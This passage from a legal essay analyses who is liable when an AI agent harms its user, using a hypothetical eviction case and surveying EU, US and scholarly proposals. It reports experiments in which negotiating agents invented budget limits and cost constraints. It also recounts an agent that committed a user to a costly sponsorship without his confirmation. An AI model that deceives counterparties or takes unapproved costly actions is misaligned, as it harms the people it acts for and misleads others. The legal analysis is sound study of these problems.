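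The tenant with the eviction notice would fare very differently under these rules. Suppose the system's answer wrongly describes the landlord's notice as faulty and leaves out a good defense, which is that the landlord had ignored her requests to fix the heating. The court will not hear that defense later, and she loses the apartment. Moving costs her $3,000, and she pays $400 a month more in rent for the year left on her lease, for a total loss of $7,800. In one version, a chatbot drafted the answer and she filed it herself, while in the other an AI agent filed it for her.

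To recover the $7,800 under any of the proposals, the tenant would have to show that the right defense would probably have kept her in the apartment. Lawyers call this the "case within a case" in legal malpractice suits. If she owed so much rent that the judge would have evicted her anyway, the mistake did not cause her loss.

### Where agency law fits AI badly

If a human agent had made this mistake, the tenant could have sued the agent. Kolt explains that the same rules do not transfer easily to software because agency law relies partly on incentives, such as a share of the profits for good work and damages for bad work. A program does not want money or fear losing its job, so a penalty can change its behavior only if a person or company pays the penalty and redesigns the program.

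The duty of loyalty is hard to apply to AI agents too. It exists mainly because human agents are tempted to put their own interests first, and Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But an agent with no self-interest can still work against its user, for example by passing her confidential information to advertisers. Telling a program to be loyal is also hard. Kolt compares this to the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to do what people actually want.

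AI agents can also delegate. AutoGPT, an early one, could create further agents to handle parts of a task. A human agent can usually appoint a subagent only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach her. Suppose the tenant's agent has another program check the notice period, and that program miscounts the days. The tenant never agreed to the second program and may not know it exists. Under the ordinary rule, the agent that appointed it would be responsible to her for its mistake, but neither program can compensate her.

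Riedl and Desai point out that people who deal with an agent need to know whom it represents, so that they can decide whether to do business and whom to hold responsible. They write that computer scientists have paid little attention to this because the standard technical model of an agent includes only the agent and its user.

### Treating AI as a product

The European Union has taken the simplest approach. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by their defective products even if they were careful. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

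The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts may take into account the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely. It can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence.

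The tenant would still not recover her $7,800. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. If losing her home caused a medically recognized psychological illness, she could claim for the illness.

In that case, it might matter who filed the answer. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's provider could compare the chatbot's draft to that column. The comparison is doubtful for a document that the chatbot wrote for one tenant, and weaker still for a program that files the document in court.

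In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A business that deployed a system could also be liable, for instance if it had substantially modified the system. The bill defines harm more broadly than the EU directive, which might help the tenant. Congress has not enacted the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, as Durbin leaves the Senate.

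Product liability is a poor fit for an agent that works as designed and still makes a bad choice. Suppose an agent picks the right defense for 97 tenants out of 100, and nobody knows how to build a better agent. The three who lose their homes will struggle to identify a defect or propose the alternative design that American courts often expect.

A tenant harmed by an AI agent's error can criticize the agent's design without explaining why the error occurred. An agent that asked every tenant about repairs before choosing a defense would have been safer, and a competitor's product may already do this. If no safer design was available, though, she bears the loss under product liability law.

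The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that someone was at fault for harm from AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims based on fault therefore remain mostly a matter of national law.

### Judging AI by human standards

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes judging an AI system's behavior by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and companies behind it responsible. Its central rule is that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. A company that uses AI to do a fiduciary's work would therefore owe its clients a fiduciary's high standard of care.

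That rule would help the tenant. If a provider offers to do a lawyer's job, she could argue that it should meet a lawyer's standard of care, both when its system advises her and when it files documents for her. She would have to prove that the work fell below that standard. The provider could argue that it had only sold her a general-purpose chatbot, which would be an easier case to make if the chatbot only drafted documents and didn't file them.

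When Ayres and Balkin apply their approach to language models, however, they move closer to product liability. In one example, someone asks a model to list a person's crimes and it invents some. Ayres and Balkin ask whether the companies that designed and trained the model took reasonable steps to reduce the risk, rather than whether a careful journalist would have checked the facts. Under that approach, the tenant would need evidence about the system's design as well as the bad answer.

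Anat Lior, a legal scholar, would instead extend vicarious liability to AI, so that an AI's principal would pay for its wrongs as an employer pays for an employee's. Lior argues that AI systems, like employees, are "under the control and guidance of human principals" (quoted in O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025, *Law-Following AI*). The injured person would have to prove that the AI did something that would be wrongful if a human did it, and that the defendant was its principal, but not that the principal was careless.

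It is difficult to decide who the principal is. If the provider is the principal, the tenant can recover from it for the agent's careless choice of defense. If the tenant is the principal, the rule gives her nothing for her own loss, and she may have to pay others whom the agent harms. The provider is the better choice here because it can test and change the system and spread the cost of errors across its customers. A company that configures its own agent and uses it to deal with the public, as Air Canada did with its chatbot, is in a different position from a tenant who types a request.

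According to O'Keefe and colleagues, a 2025 Rhode Island bill, H 5224, would have made developers of certain AI models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if a model did something that would be negligent, intentionally wrongful or criminal for a human adult. The legislature did not pass it that year. The bill would probably not have helped the tenant, because she was the agent's user rather than a third party.

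California has enacted a narrower rule, AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new right to sue or make anyone automatically liable. The tenant would still have to prove negligence or another claim, and the provider could still dispute causation or argue that she was partly at fault. The law would help her more against the provider of the agent that filed than against the chatbot's provider, which would be more likely to blame her decision to file.

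A provider could also argue that it could not have foreseen this particular mistake, because the process that led the model from her lease to the wrong defense was too complex to predict. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that foreseeing such mistakes in general can establish a duty of care, but notes that this does not determine how to divide the blame among the provider, the user and others.

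### Inferring intent from behavior

Choosing the wrong defense is a careless mistake, so the tenant would not need to prove intent. Other claims do require proof of intent, including fraud and Nippon Life's claim that OpenAI induced a customer to break a settlement. Ayres and Balkin propose presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose looking for evidence of purpose in the program's behavior. They note that courts already infer people's intentions from their actions, and attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds.

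In the first experiment, an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the researchers caused a series of failures, such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It almost never just repeated a command that had failed.

In the second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software license 100 times without templates or suggested tactics. They reached a deal every time. They also invented budget limits and claimed cost constraints that their instructions had not mentioned.

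The negotiation result matters more for liability. A tenant's agent might tell her landlord that she cannot pay more than $1,100 a month, though she never said so. Gervais and Nay argue that a company will struggle to call such deception an accident if it knows agents do this. They would generally hold the principal to what an agent says within its authority.

The server experiment is weaker evidence because sticking to a user's goal does not show that an agent aimed at some harm along the way, which Nippon Life would have to prove. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction, so the results need independent checking.

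Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional: how much initiative it took, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behavior is to explain, and how risky the setting was. Initiative and persistence are plausible evidence of purpose, but difficulty of explanation is not, because an unexplained act may well be an accident. That difficulty is a better reason to make the company that controls the system explain what happened, and Gervais and Nay also propose that courts draw conclusions against defendants who cannot.

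Gervais and Nay argue that attributing intentions to a program would not effectively make it a legal person, because a court would do so only for a particular legal question, a human or company would still pay, and the program would gain no rights. They are right, since courts can hold a company responsible for a product's behavior without letting the product own property or sue.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, similarly propose using an AI's pursuit of goals as evidence about intent, its predictions as evidence about foresight, and its safety features as evidence about care. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user made a lawful request and the developer sold a general-purpose product, so each can argue that the agent acted independently.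 Mukherjee and Chang would trace how each party's choices contributed to the copying and divide the liability accordingly.

### Giving AI agents legal duties

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require their makers to design them to fulfill those duties. An agent would be a "legal actor" that can break the law, but not a legal person with rights. They are mainly concerned with future agents as capable as human experts, especially in government, where officials might have agents carry out unlawful orders that human employees would refuse.

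People would still be liable under this proposal, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which people. A legislature could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, make deployers strictly liable for agents that do not, or penalize people who knowingly use such agents. A claimant would typically have to prove that the agent violated a legal duty, that it was not designed to follow the law, and that the violation harmed her. They also suggest that courts or legislatures could allow claims for purely financial losses when an agent acts unlawfully. For high-stakes government work, they favor testing agents before deployment, because lawsuits come too late and officials often have immunity.

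Critics object that an AI system is a tool, and that only its users can have duties. O'Keefe and colleagues reply with the example of a knife. People blame the person who stabs someone, not the knife. But if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they argue, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

The example supports a design rule more clearly than it supports duties for knives, because lawmakers could require manufacturers to make knives that retract. It becomes more useful to speak of an agent's own duties when the agent does so many kinds of work that nobody could list the relevant legal rules in advance. A developer would then have to train it to find and apply the law that fits each task.

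This approach does not require making AI a legal person, which Idaho and Utah have forbidden by statute. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it, and giving the agent legal personhood would not provide one.

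The tenant would gain little from a law-following agent, since making a weak argument in good faith is not illegal. She might have a claim if the agent had lied to the court about the notice, and then it would matter that the agent filed the papers. A strictly law-following agent might also refuse to help her, because practicing law without a license is a crime in many states.

### Dividing liability by who controlled the means

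In March 2026, The New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. As Yao recounts, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman while Heyneman slept. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

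Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor, because he set the goal but the agent chose the means. Such a customer is generally not liable for careless methods that she neither controlled nor approved. Yao would therefore hold liable the company that let the agent make large financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share liability if he had knowingly let the agent sign contracts at its own discretion.

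When a person acts on an AI's recommendation, by contrast, the provider may be liable if it presented false information with unjustified confidence. If the provider showed its sources and uncertainty and the user ignored them, the user bears some or all of the fault. Yao adds a rule for an agent that replaces the user's goal with one of its own. This resembles an employee's "frolic," so the user would not be liable and the developer would face strict product liability.

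A court would choose among these rules by reading the interaction log, which records the user's instructions and the agent's actions. It would ask whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without confirmation. The sponsorship was a way of getting Heyneman into Davos, so it was not a frolic, but it was a major financial commitment that he had not confirmed.

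The comparison with a contractor has limits. Software can't be held liable for careless methods as a human contractor can, so Yao holds the company behind it liable instead. That is a policy choice the contractor rule doesn't require. The rule also covers injuries, not contracts, so the organizers could still have argued that Heyneman was bound by the deal because the agent negotiated for him and appeared to have his authority. Under DeMott's reading of agency law, the user of a program has no frolic defense, so courts that follow her would have to depart from that reading to adopt Yao's proposal.

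The log is a practical problem because the company that keeps it is usually the one with the most to lose. Yao proposes requiring records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and letting courts presume that any missing records would have counted against the company. Courts already do this when a party destroys evidence, so the remedy is realistic.

For the tenant, the outcome depends on who filed the answer. If the chatbot told her flatly that the notice was faulty, the provider could be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it warned her that it had not checked her state's notice period, she might share the fault. This part of the test assumes users can question advice. Yao developed it from cases about doctors and lawyers, and it would be harsh to expect the same of a tenant with only a few days to respond.

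Filing an answer has legal consequences, so the AI agent should have shown it to her and asked for approval first. If it did not, the provider fell short of Yao's standard. But she would also have to show that a request for approval would have prevented the loss, and she might well have approved a defense she couldn't judge. The request would protect her better if the agent were about to promise the landlord $200 more a month, because she knows whether she can afford to pay that.

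### Requiring providers to be loyal

Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that digital companies should be "information fiduciaries," with duties to the people whose data they collect and use. A provider that knows a tenant's income, lease and fears would owe her a duty of loyalty because she had to trust it with that information. To hold the provider liable, she would have to prove that the duty applied and that the provider had put its own or someone else's interests ahead of hers.

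Kolt describes how such a duty might work for AI agents. A provider's agent would have to disclose conflicts of interest and keep information confidential when disclosing it would hurt the user. Courts or regulators could also presume disloyalty unless the provider explained how the agent's actions had served the user. This presumption would make a large difference because users rarely have access to evidence that their agent favored someone else.

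Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks adequate tools for the "shadow principals" behind AI agents, but that lawmakers should adapt it rather than abandon it. Senator Brian Schatz has repeatedly introduced the Data Care Act, which would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but Congress has never passed it.

Legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to its users if its managers owe a duty to shareholders and it makes money by exploiting users' data. Balkin replied that managers may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. That resolves the legal conflict, but a provider that earns referral fees would still have a financial incentive to test the limits of its duty to users.

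A duty of loyalty would help the tenant if the system dropped the heating defense because the provider also sold services to landlords, but not if the system made a mistake. Dropping the defense for that reason would be disloyal whether the system drafted the answer or filed it. But an agent with the power to settle could also complete a disloyal deal before she learned of it.

### What changes when the agent files

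The table compares the two versions of the tenant's case. It assumes that she can prove the right defense would have saved her home.

| Rule | Chatbot drafts and she files | AI agent files | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | No recovery for financial loss | No recovery for financial loss | None for the $7,800; a claim for illness becomes stronger |
| Reasonable care | Provider pays if it was careless, but can blame her for filing | Provider pays if it was careless; in California it cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Provider loses its best defense |
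| Vicarious liability, provider as principal | Provider pays if the advice would be careless from a human | Provider pays if the work would be careless from a human | Little |
| Vicarious liability, tenant as principal | She bears her own loss | She bears her own loss and may owe others | She is worse off |
| Law-following duties | No recovery for an honest mistake | No recovery for an honest mistake | Matters if the agent lies to the court |
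| Control of the means | Depends on the warnings and sources she saw | Depends on whether the agent asked her to confirm | A different test applies |
| Loyalty | Recovery only if the provider favored someone else | Recovery only if the provider favored someone else | None for the defense; more risk of a disloyal settlement |

Whether the user or the agent files the draft matters more under the rule of reasonable care than under the other rules. If the user files it, her decision comes between the provider's mistake and the loss, and the provider can argue that she should have checked the draft. That argument is weak if she had no way to recognize the mistake, and weaker still if the agent filed without showing her anything.

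Winning a lawsuit would not guarantee that a person harmed by an AI agent got paid. Gervais and Nay note that in several American states an AI system can run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Such a company might have almost no assets. They suggest mandatory insurance or a shared compensation fund. Yao reports that insurers have begun selling AI liability coverage to businesses.

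A compensation fund might suit the tenant best, because it could pay small claims without a trial. To prove that the provider designed its system carelessly, she would probably need an expert witness, whose fees could easily exceed $7,800.
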